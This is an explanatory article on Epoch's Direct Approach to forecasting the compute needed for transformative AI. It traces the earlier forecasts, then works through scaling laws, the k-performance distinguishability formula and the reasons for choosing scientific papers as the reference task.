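# The Direct Approach to estimating the training compute needed for transformative AI

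## Forecasting AI from training compute before 2023

The Direct Approach is a method for estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how large a training run must be before an expert can no longer tell a language model's writing from a human's over the length of a demanding task, such as a scientific paper. It treats this estimate as a soft upper bound, because other methods may reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that studies trends in AI. Their method grew out of earlier attempts to forecast AI from training computation.

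The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky briefly defines it as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His longer definition gives three ways to qualify. AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Or the main driver of the transition could be surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual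 task a human can. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences but was poor at everything else could still count as transformative.

Karnofsky found few trends that could help predict when transformative AI would arrive. The most relevant work he knew of estimated when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain, but he thought the answer had very limited bearing on what AI would be able to do. Later forecasters looked instead at the computation used to train AI systems.

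A language model is a large formula that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Researchers measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter per training token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

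Algorithms also improve, so reaching a given ability takes less computation each year. To compare runs from different years, forecasters use effective FLOP, the number of FLOP that an earlier year's algorithms would have needed for the same result. For example, if a 2023 run uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a result that would have taken $10^{25}$ FLOP with 2020 methods, it counts as $10^{25}$ effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

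### Biological Anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in July 2020, usually known as Biological Anchors. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) treats computation as the main bottleneck and splits the forecast into two parts. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* shows this structure in diagrams. The first part estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The second estimates when a developer could afford that much, using separate forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute required. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the largest run possible in a given year, and adjusting for algorithmic progress converts this to the equivalent compute with 2020 algorithms. The probability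 that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the probability that the training requirement falls below this figure.

Cotra had no transformative model to measure, so she estimated the compute requirement from biology, using the human brain as a working example. Three of her six anchors start from the brain's computing power. She assumed that a transformative model would perform about $10^{16}$ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She then estimated that the model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, based on the fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks. Training compute is then the product of the FLOP per second of experience, the seconds of experience that make up one useful data point, and the number of data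 points that a model of that size needs.

The middle quantity, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls might need only seconds or minutes of experience per data point, while abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might need years. She therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors, and their median estimates run from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP. The genome anchor assumes about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the evolution anchor uses the computation nervous systems performed over all of animal evolution. Cotra put 90 percent of her weight on the six anchors together and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are too low.

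The combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu object to that width and to the many free variables behind it. Their more important objection to the method is that biological anchors forecast only the final, human-level system, so nobody can check the model against weaker systems that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible, and notes that Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. The error in the date could come from the assumptions about prices, spending or algorithms, so it does not show that the biological half of the model is wrong.

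In her report, Cotra also considered the simpler method of plotting model performance against training compute and extending the curve until it reaches the transformative level. She set this aside because it was unclear which measure of performance to plot. For example, no score on a set of exam questions naturally marks the point at which AI would transform the economy.

### Barnett's extrapolation of perplexity

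A year later, Barnett (2021) proposed in *Forecasting progress in language models* a measure that does have a natural end point, which is how well a model predicts human text. If a model gives "homework" a 50 percent probability of following "The dog ate my", and that is the next word, the word's surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. At 10 percent the surprise is 2.30 nats, and at 1 percent it is 4.61. The average surprise over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Others report perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so a model with a perplexity of 12 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

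No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Barnett explains this with coins. A fair coin carries one bit of surprise per flip however clever the guesser. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries 0.47 bits, since the guesser can safely bet on heads and is only occasionally wrong. The average surprise that remains for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the source, and a model's loss splits exactly into that entropy and a penalty for the model's own errors:

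$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q$ is the model's distribution. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Barnett defined "human-level" as a KL divergence of zero, which means the model's loss equals the entropy of the text. He conceded that this standard is strictly superhuman, since no person predicts other people's writing that well.

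Barnett took the entropy of English from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated it in the early 1950s at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon based this partly on how well people could guess text when they saw 100 characters of it. Barnett collected record results from Papers With Code, a website that tracked published benchmark scores, and kept the benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers, including one from 2020 or later. He fitted a straight line to entropy over time for each benchmark and noted when it crossed 0.6 bits per character. One fitting method gave a median crossing date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024. The dates varied widely between benchmarks, with some less than a year away and one in 2034, but moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed each date by a few years at most. Barnett concluded that a human-level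 language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s.

Barnett himself listed several weaknesses. He had not measured the entropy of any benchmark's own text, the records came from user submissions, and some of the models had used extra training data. He also pointed out that a model of human text predicts what people write. Given the opening of a paper that claims to settle P = NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, the most likely continuation may be a crank's proof, even if a correct one exists. The straight line proved to be the most serious weakness. Barnett admitted to using it "blindly", and a falling straight line will cross any level the forecaster chooses.

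### The Chinchilla scaling law

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula for the shape of the curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

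$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with the loss in nats per token. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by using a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters predicts less well than the ideal. The third is the loss added by finite training, since the model sees only $D$ tokens and takes a limited number of steps. The last two terms together are the reducible loss. A loss of 1.69 nats corresponds to 2.44 bits per token, and if a token is about four characters, that is close to Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the training data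 mixed books with web pages and computer code.

A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against the amount of training text. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. It can be found by replacing $D$ with $C/6N$, where $C$ is the budget in FLOP, and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $N$ to zero. The best model size then grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, with exponents of about 0.45 and 0.55 on the fitted values. Two other methods in the same paper put both exponents at roughly one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio of tokens to parameters changes little as budgets grow because it varies as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and this exponent is near zero when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close.

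DeepMind tested the prediction against its earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a reducible loss of 0.30 nats for Gopher, mostly from the shortage of data, and 0.25 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only training loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for much longer.

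It is less clear how well the formula holds outside the range of the original experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they noticed curvature at high compute budgets that their power laws don't capture. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that *Chinchilla* forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run widens. The formula's constants have also been under revision since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit.

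Even if the scaling law is accurate, no finite amount of compute can reach human level as Barnett defined it. His target was a loss equal to the entropy of human text, which is $E$ in the formula. The other two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, but neither reaches zero at any finite size. Along the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss falls as roughly $C^{-0.15}$, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of what remains. Ten such increases, a factor of ten billion, would still leave about 3 percent of the original reducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that copying human performance perfectly would take infinite computation if the law is accurate. A usable threshold therefore has to be somewhere above $E$, and neither the scaling law nor the 2021 trend lines showed how far above.

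## How the February 2023 report turns a model's loss into a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu find a usable threshold above $E$ by working out how long a judge would have to read before telling a model's text from a person's. They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work on a task from an expert's, the model is at least as good at the task as the expert. They call this assumption "indistinguishability implies competence".

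Barnett defends this in a blog post that accompanied the report, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. If a model were worse than people at some part of the task, a judge could identify it by that defect in its output. For example, a model can program, at least in a functional sense, if it writes long, new programs that match those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they compile and run. If its programs crashed more often than people's, the judge could use the crashes to identify it. The judge doesn't need to be able to do the task. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, treat any check on a stretch of text as a judge of this kind, and point out that checking is often much easier than writing. Solving a large logic puzzle may take an impractical amount of computation, while verifying a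 solution takes very little.

The assumption goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. The judge in the Direct Approach can read but not ask questions. This makes the test easier for the machine, since a questioner can ask about a suspected weakness. The simpler test is useful because its result is a number of tokens, which a forecaster can connect to a model's loss.

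Copying human behaviour is sufficient for competence but not necessary, so the compute needed to copy people is only a soft upper bound on the compute needed to match their competence. A Go program, for example, can play far better than any person and still make moves that no person would make, so a judge would identify it quickly. Barnett concedes in the blog post that the bound could be so far above the true requirement that the approach becomes "fairly useless". Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant but wanted its output labelled more plainly as an upper bound on compute that holds only if the scaling laws continue and the supporting assumptions are roughly right.

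### k-performance

A model's k-performance is the length of text that a judge must read. Barnett and Besiroglu define it informally as the average number of samples from the model that a given judge needs to reliably distinguish its behaviour from a human expert's. They let the judge be arbitrarily strong, with unlimited time and any tools.

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example, counting each move as one sample. A model with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster can play 250 moves, on average, before the grandmaster reliably recognises it as a machine. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the model's play would usually pass for a grandmaster's over a single game. They infer that the model must play about as well as a grandmaster, or better. The compute needed to reach a k-performance of 250 would therefore be an upper bound on the compute needed for a grandmaster-level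 program. A low k-performance would not show that a program plays badly, because the strongest engines may play so well that they are recognisable within a few moves. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing the method on chess, Go and tic-tac-toe, where they could compare its upper bounds with the compute that developers actually used.

For a language model, one sample is one token. The remaining problem is to convert the loss, which researchers can measure and extrapolate, into a number of tokens.

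### The judge's running score

The derivation starts with an ideal judge, who knows the exact probability of every token both in human text ($p$) and in the model's text ($q$). Assume for now that each token is independent of the others. The judge begins with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by $p(x)/q(x)$ for each token $x$. If people use a word 2 percent of the time and the model uses it 1 percent of the time, seeing it doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge can keep a running score:

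$$\ln \frac{P(\text{human} \mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}{P(\text{model} \mid x_1,\dots,x_k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The word in the example adds 0.69 to the score. A word that the model uses three times as often as people do subtracts 1.10. When a person wrote the text, the average change per token is

$$\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D_{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

On average, each token raises an ideal judge's score by the KL divergence, which equals the model's cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the text. If $E$ in the scaling law is that entropy, the average rise per token equals the reducible loss, so a model with a lower loss gives the judge less evidence per token.

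The judge also needs a rule for when to stop reading, and uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The judge picks a confidence level $\gamma$ and reads until the score reaches either $\ln(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, which means "human", or $-\ln(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, which means "machine". The boundaries are at ±2.20 (ln 9) for 90 percent confidence and ±4.60 for 99 percent. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024), an essay that re-derives the method, describes the score as a random walk with drift, meaning that it tends towards one boundary but fluctuates along the way.

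A result known as Wald's identity gives the average length of the test. It states that the average score at the stop equals the average number of tokens read times the average change per token. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the judge stops almost exactly on a boundary. A judge who stops at 90 percent confidence is right nine times in ten and wrong once in ten, so the average final score in the direction of the truth is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9$, or $0.8 \ln 9 = 1.76$. Dividing by the change per token gives the expected number of tokens $K$:

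$$\mathbb{E}[K] \approx \frac{(2\gamma - 1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{D_{KL}} = \frac{1.76}{D_{KL}} \quad \text{at } \gamma = 0.9$$

The appendix where Barnett and Besiroglu derive this has two misprints. It gives the boundary as $\ln \gamma$ instead of $\ln(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, and one of its two final formulas has a stray minus sign. With the sign removed, the final formulas still give 1.76. Liu uses a simpler version, with odds of ten to one and no allowance for wrong verdicts. Its numerator is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ instead of 1.76, which makes every length about 30 percent longer.

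If a model's reducible loss is 0.24 nats per token, roughly that of Chinchilla, an ideal judge needs 1.76/0.24, or about 7 tokens (around six English words), to reach 90 percent confidence. It needs 19 tokens to reach 99 percent. These numbers are small because the judge is assumed to know both sets of probabilities exactly. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length, so for the judge to need 1,000 tokens to reach 90 percent confidence, the reducible loss would have to be 0.0018 nats per token, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's.

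Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) had already derived the link between loss and detection in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, for a judge who reads a fixed number of tokens, $n$. They were worried about machine-written misinformation and wanted to know how well any detector could do. If the judge accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of failing to detect machine-written text shrinks roughly as $e^{-n D_{KL}}$. When $D_{KL}$ is 0.24 nats, every ten extra tokens cut that chance by a factor of about eleven. Barnett and Besiroglu used the relation in reverse, to work out how good a model must be to escape detection for a given length of text.

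### Two weak points in the formula

One weak point is the direction of the KL divergence. k-performance concerns a judge who reads the model's output, but the training loss measures how well the model predicts human text. When the model writes the text, the judge's score drifts at the rate $D_{KL}(q \parallel p)$, with the two distributions swapped, which the training loss does not measure. Liu treats the two divergences as equal, arguing that they converge as the model comes close to human text.

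An inequality in Cao and Vempala avoids the problem. They define a judge's advantage as how often the judge calls machine text "machine" minus how often the judge calls human text "machine". If $d$ is the KL divergence per token in the direction that the loss measures, a judge who reads $k$ tokens has an advantage of at most $\sqrt{kd/2}$. A judge who is right nine times in ten on both kinds of text has an advantage of 0.8, and so must read at least $1.28/d$ tokens. At 0.24 nats that is a little over 5 tokens, close to the 7 from Wald's test, and the inequality does not require the tokens to be independent. The basic relation, that length is inversely proportional to reducible loss, therefore seems sound.

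The other weak point is the assumption that the judge stops almost exactly on the boundary. Sempere notes that this fails when a model's output is nearly perfect but occasionally contains an obvious sign that a machine made it, such as a malformed hand in a picture or an unnatural move in Go. Suppose people make a certain mistake once in 100,000 tokens, a model makes it once in 1,000, and their writing is otherwise identical. A single mistake shifts the odds by a factor of a hundred, far past the boundary of nine to one. A judge reading the model's text usually stops at the first mistake, and the average stopping point is about 890 tokens. The formula predicts 1,860 tokens with the divergence that the loss measures and 490 with the swapped divergence. Errors of a factor of two are small next to the method's other uncertainties, and Sempere didn't expect this assumption to do much harm either.

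### Tokens that depend on each other

In real text, the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. For example, "York" is much more likely after "New". The judge can still keep score using the probability of each token given everything before it, but the simple averaging argument no longer applies because it assumes independent draws. Barnett and Besiroglu restore it by treating language as a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics are the same wherever in the text one starts reading. Ergodic means that one sufficiently long text has the statistics of the whole language, so an average over that text equals an average over all texts.

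By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, the surprise per token of a long passage from such a process approaches a constant, which is the entropy under the true distribution and the cross-entropy under the model. The judge's score after $k$ tokens of human text is the difference between the two total surprises. This is approximately $k \times D_{KL}$, as in the independent case, so the formula for the number of tokens still applies. Because the theorem concerns the limit of very long texts, the approximation is more reliable for a whole paper than for a seven-token snippet.

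Barnett and Besiroglu offer the assumption that natural language is stationary and ergodic as a useful approximation. They admit it is neither, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. Part of the assumption can be dropped, because *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves without assuming stationarity that when a language model writes a long text, the text's average surprisal per token under that model converges to the average entropy of the model's token distributions. The judge also needs the probability that a person would have written the same text, which the proof does not cover.

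In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how far the dependence reaches in English. They tested four models on passages from web pages and recorded how predictable the next character became as the models were given more of the preceding text. Predictability on web text was still improving at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau, whereas Shannon had thought it levelled off after about 100 characters. For poems, it did seem to level off. The researchers also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found small but significant correlations across thousands of characters.

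*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes this slow improvement to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, which a reader gradually resolves. If each document has its own hidden settings, such as a subject and an author's habits, no single document shows the whole language, and text is not ergodic. Liu gives the standard fix, which is to sort texts into types that are each ergodic and apply the theorem to each type separately. This changes the average length. Suppose half of all documents have a KL divergence of 0.40 nats per token and half have 0.08. The average is 0.24, for which the formula gives 7 tokens, but the judge needs about 4 tokens for one half and 22 for the other, or 13 on average. Variation between documents always raises the average length, which makes a model harder to detect than its average loss suggests, so the method's upper bound tends to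 be too high.

Events outside the text cause more serious trouble, and they push the other way. A reader who commented on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggested thinking of every text as the second half of a sequence whose first half is whatever happened in the world before someone wrote it. A newspaper's report of yesterday's rainfall depends on how much rain fell. A model that had learned the statistics of weather reports perfectly would write a plausible figure, and a judge who read only the text could not fault it. But k-performance allows the judge any tools, including a rain gauge. If $w$ stands for the state of the world, then on average over possible worlds

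$$\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[D_{KL}\big(p(x \mid w) \parallel q(x)\big)\right] = D_{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel q(x)\big) + I(x;w)$$

The last term is the mutual information between text and world, or how much knowing the facts helps in predicting what people write. It can't be negligible for scientific papers, since a paper's results come from measurements that its earlier paragraphs do not determine. Training on text alone reduces the first term on the right and leaves the second unchanged. The commenter concluded that assuming ergodicity biases the method towards early dates, but added that developers could fix the problem by letting models act and see the results during training, which is easiest in programming and mathematics.

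Sempere raises a related doubt about papers that report new discoveries. It is unclear whether the process in question covers the texts people have written, those they will write or all those they could write, and a model's training data contains only the first kind. A commenter on the blog post similarly argued that an important paper goes beyond all previous papers, so the formula might only measure how well a model can rehash them. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote poems that were not in its training data. Poems show that a model can produce new combinations, but they are weak evidence that it can produce new results that are also true.

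### From the ideal judge to a human one

No person knows the exact probability of every token, so a human expert needs more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent the shortfall by one number, the slowdown factor $s$, which is at least 1. A human judge's update after each token is

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \frac{\ln(\text{Bayes factor})}{s}$$

where the Bayes factor is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ by which an ideal judge would multiply the odds. If $s$ is 10, evidence that ought to double the odds raises them by only 7 percent.

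The report also describes this shortfall as the judge noticing only a fraction of the evidence but weighing that fraction correctly. In its example, a judge has to tell a painter's image from a computer's. People look for visible flaws, while an ideal judge could in theory draw strong conclusions from a single pixel. A judge who notices one piece of evidence in ten makes the same average progress as one who notices everything but updates at a tenth of the proper rate, so the slowdown factor is one divided by the fraction noticed.

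In both descriptions, the human needs $s$ times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so k-performance is multiplied by the slowdown factor $s$. (The report mistakenly describes it as scaled by the inverse of the factor, even though a slower judge has to read more.) The model that an ideal judge identifies in 7 tokens would take about 73 tokens for a judge with a factor of 10 and about 370 for one with a factor of 50. Epoch's staff guessed that the factor was between about 10 and 290.

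The two descriptions match only in the size of the average update. The inattentive judge who feels 90 percent sure is right 90 percent of the time, but the slow updater who feels equally sure has gathered $s$ times as much evidence as that confidence requires. With a factor of 10, the slow updater would be wrong less than once in a billion verdicts. Such a judge almost never stops at the wrong boundary, so the average final score is the full ln 9, and the test takes 25 percent longer than it does for the inattentive judge. Sempere's related objection to slow updating is that people could notice that they update too slowly, estimate by how much, and correct for it. This objection does not apply to partial attention, because a judge cannot correct for unseen evidence, so partial attention is the better justification for the factor.

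Sempere suspected that people also misread the direction of some evidence, taking it for "human" when it points to "machine". In a simple version, a judge who reads 45 percent of the evidence backwards makes, on average, a tenth of the ideal judge's progress, which looks like a slowdown factor of 10. But the misread evidence still moves the judge's score by full steps. If each step is small, the judge soon feels 90 percent sure and is right only about 55 percent of the time. A single factor can describe such judges only if they learn how often they are wrong and wait for more evidence.

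Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90 percent of the time, and would practise until they were good at it. The slowdown factor is the average number of tokens they needed, divided by the number an ideal judge would have needed. Repeating the experiment with different models would show whether the factor is constant, as Barnett and Besiroglu predicted. It may well vary. If developers remove the flaws that people can see before the ones they can't, the factor will rise as models improve, and human judges will become unable to tell a model from a person earlier than a constant factor implies.

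Liu saw that the ideal judge is hard to score in practice, because its score on a passage depends on the exact probability that a person would write that passage. Nobody knows that probability for a phrase such as "technically fork", which may never have appeared in the corpus. Liu's solution is to have volunteers tell apart two language models, whose probabilities are both known. Barnett and Besiroglu can avoid the difficulty by using only the average score, which they get from the KL divergence. For human text, however, they have to take that divergence from the reducible loss, so the measurement depends on how they interpret $E$.

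### What the irreducible loss measures

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* disputed that interpretation, arguing that $E$ is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit. Another architecture would have a different limit, so $E$ need not be connected to the entropy of text. The commenter added that people are much worse than GPT models at predicting the next token, so a loss near $E$ could hardly indicate human-level reasoning.

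The complaint about prediction does not apply to the Direct Approach, in which a judge compares the model's writing with a human author's. People are poor at guessing each other's next word, but whatever they write is human text by definition. The complaint would have applied to Barnett's 2021 forecast, which defined human level by prediction. Barnett gave a similar answer and said that several readers of the draft had made the same mistake.

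He largely accepted the complaint about $E$. He argued that the limiting loss of a broad enough family of models should equal the entropy of the text, because entropy can be defined as the limit of better and better approximations. But he agreed that real models would probably not reach that limit, partly because they can only look back over a limited window of text. Scheibner and colleagues' findings support that concession. If earlier text keeps improving predictions out to thousands of characters, a model with a short window has a limiting loss above the text's entropy. Scheibner and colleagues also found that a model in training learns short-range patterns quickly and long-range ones much more slowly.

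A longer window would not remove every gap between a model's loss and the entropy of the text. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The continuation is determined, so its entropy is zero. A person can write such sentences for very large numbers by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is infeasible once the primes are large enough. Its loss on such text therefore stays above the entropy at any practical size, and a judge can check its answer by multiplication.

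Independent estimates of entropy are too rough to determine the size of the gap. Liu converts Chinchilla's $E$ to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates, from guessing games and from programs that compress Wikipedia, are around 0.8. Most of those are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the lower figure. The difference is about 0.8 nats per token, more than three times Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. Sempere calls $E$ a dangling parameter because researchers can estimate it only by fitting it together with the other constants of the scaling law.

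The exact value of $E$ matters less than this suggests, because Barnett and Besiroglu calculate the reducible loss from the other two terms of the scaling law and never subtract $E$ from a measured loss. An error that multiplied every KL divergence by the same amount would also do no harm once someone had measured the slowdown factor, since the measured factor would correct for it. A constant gap between $E$ and the true entropy would do harm, because it would give the ideal judge extra evidence on every token, however much compute went into training. If the gap were only 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge would need at most about 176 tokens on average to detect the model, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need at most about 1,760. Such a model could not stay undetected for the length of a scientific paper at any amount of training compute, even though the scaling law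 would give a finite compute requirement.

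## Why the report chose scientific research as its reference task

The formula for k-performance converts any loss into a length of text. To get a FLOP threshold from it, a forecaster must first decide how much text a model must be able to write while passing as human, which depends on the task. A model that can pass as human only for the length of a tweet will not bring on an industrial revolution. Barnett and Besiroglu mark the lengths of a tweet, a short blog post, a scientific manuscript and a book on their chart of k-performance against training compute, and the curves give a compute estimate for each. The reference task is the one whose mastery they treat as the arrival of transformative AI.

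The report calls its guess about the right length "extremely speculative" and says it probably adds more uncertainty than the scaling law does. For many tasks, forecasters have only intuition to guide this guess, but scientific papers at least have a typical length. Sempere, in his April 2023 review, expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue. He was wary of a formula with so many adjustable constants, and recalled the joke that four parameters can fit an elephant and a fifth can make it wiggle its trunk. He found the guesses about length unobjectionable, though he had not examined them closely. Larger training runs can test the scaling law, but they can't show how long a text a model must be able to pass off as human-written before it could transform the economy.

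### The case for science

Epoch expected that if software alone transforms the world, it will most likely do so by automating science. *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' May 2024 guide to the method, quotes this reasoning from Epoch's blog post. A language model could in principle supply ideas and designs that make other work more productive, though it cannot build a house or harvest a field. In the 2023 write-up of its interactive forecasting model, Epoch adds that cheaply automating a task such as research would probably speed up economic growth significantly.

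Karnofsky had already put automated science first among the ways AI could qualify as transformative. He later focused on systems that could automate science in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, and named them PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

The choice was also practical because, as Barnett argues in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, many transformative tasks can arguably be turned into language tasks, and the best data on scaling came from language models. Scientists have also written millions of papers that a model can learn from and a judge can compare with the model's own. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch also regarded producing papers as "the hardest bottleneck" in science, so a model that could do it should manage the easier parts of the job. That is plausible for mathematicians, whose work consists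 mostly of written arguments, but the bottleneck for biologists may be the months they spend growing cells.

Epoch endorsed the choice more strongly in some documents than in others. Barnett's post uses scientific research "for illustration", while the write-up of the interactive model calls it a strong candidate for a transformative task. Barnett and Ege Erdil later argued, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs.

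### How long the writing has to pass

Barnett's post puts the average scientific paper at between 3,000 and 10,000 words. Epoch AI works out a single figure in a footnote. It takes the average length of a paper in 2014, 8.4 pages, from an analysis of 120 million papers by Fire and Guestrin, and assumes 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token:

$$\frac{8.4 \times 500}{0.75} = 5{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

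The footnote misprints the last unit as tokens per word, which would give 3,150 tokens instead.

Epoch used this length only as an anchor. Its staff estimated the k-performance that transformative AI would need, and Epoch combined their answers into a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. The 80 percent interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The February report gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of almost exactly the same distribution, 3,129 and 141,714 tokens.

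The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, $\sqrt{2{,}000 \times 222{,}000}$, or about 21,000 tokens. That is roughly 16,000 words, nearly four average papers. The bottom of the interval is three pages and the top is about forty papers. Only about a quarter of the probability lies below the length of one paper.

It makes sense to require a k-performance longer than one paper because k-performance is an average, and a judge who needs 5,600 tokens on average will often need fewer. If the evidence builds up in many small steps, a judge working to 90 percent confidence will reach a verdict before the end of a 5,600-token paper about 63 percent of the time. Nine in ten of those verdicts will be right, so the judge would identify the model from more than half of its papers. If the model's k-performance is 21,000 tokens, the judge reaches a verdict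 within a single paper only about 7 percent of the time.

A longer requirement also tests more of what scientists do. Researchers build on their own earlier results, and someone who reads several of their papers can notice when one contradicts another. Sempere restates the argument in terms of a model that an expert can tell from a talented scientist only after reading multiple papers. Convergence Analysis likewise suggests that the model might have to fool a judge over a larger body of literature. The distribution allows for such views, but its width comes from a staff poll, and nobody had measured how the value of a model's research depends on how much it can write before an expert can tell it from a scientist.

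### From convincing papers to research

Sempere's main suggestion to Barnett and Besiroglu was to set out every assumption, perhaps in a chart. For the reference task, the argument goes as follows:

1. The scaling law and the slowdown factor give the average length that an expert must read to tell a model's scientific writing from a scientist's.
2. If that length is well above the length of a paper, experts usually cannot tell the model's papers from scientists' papers.
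3. Because indistinguishability implies competence, the model's papers are at least as good as the scientists'.
4. Good papers are the result of good research, so a model that reliably writes them can do research.
5. Cheap, automated research would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the model is transformative.

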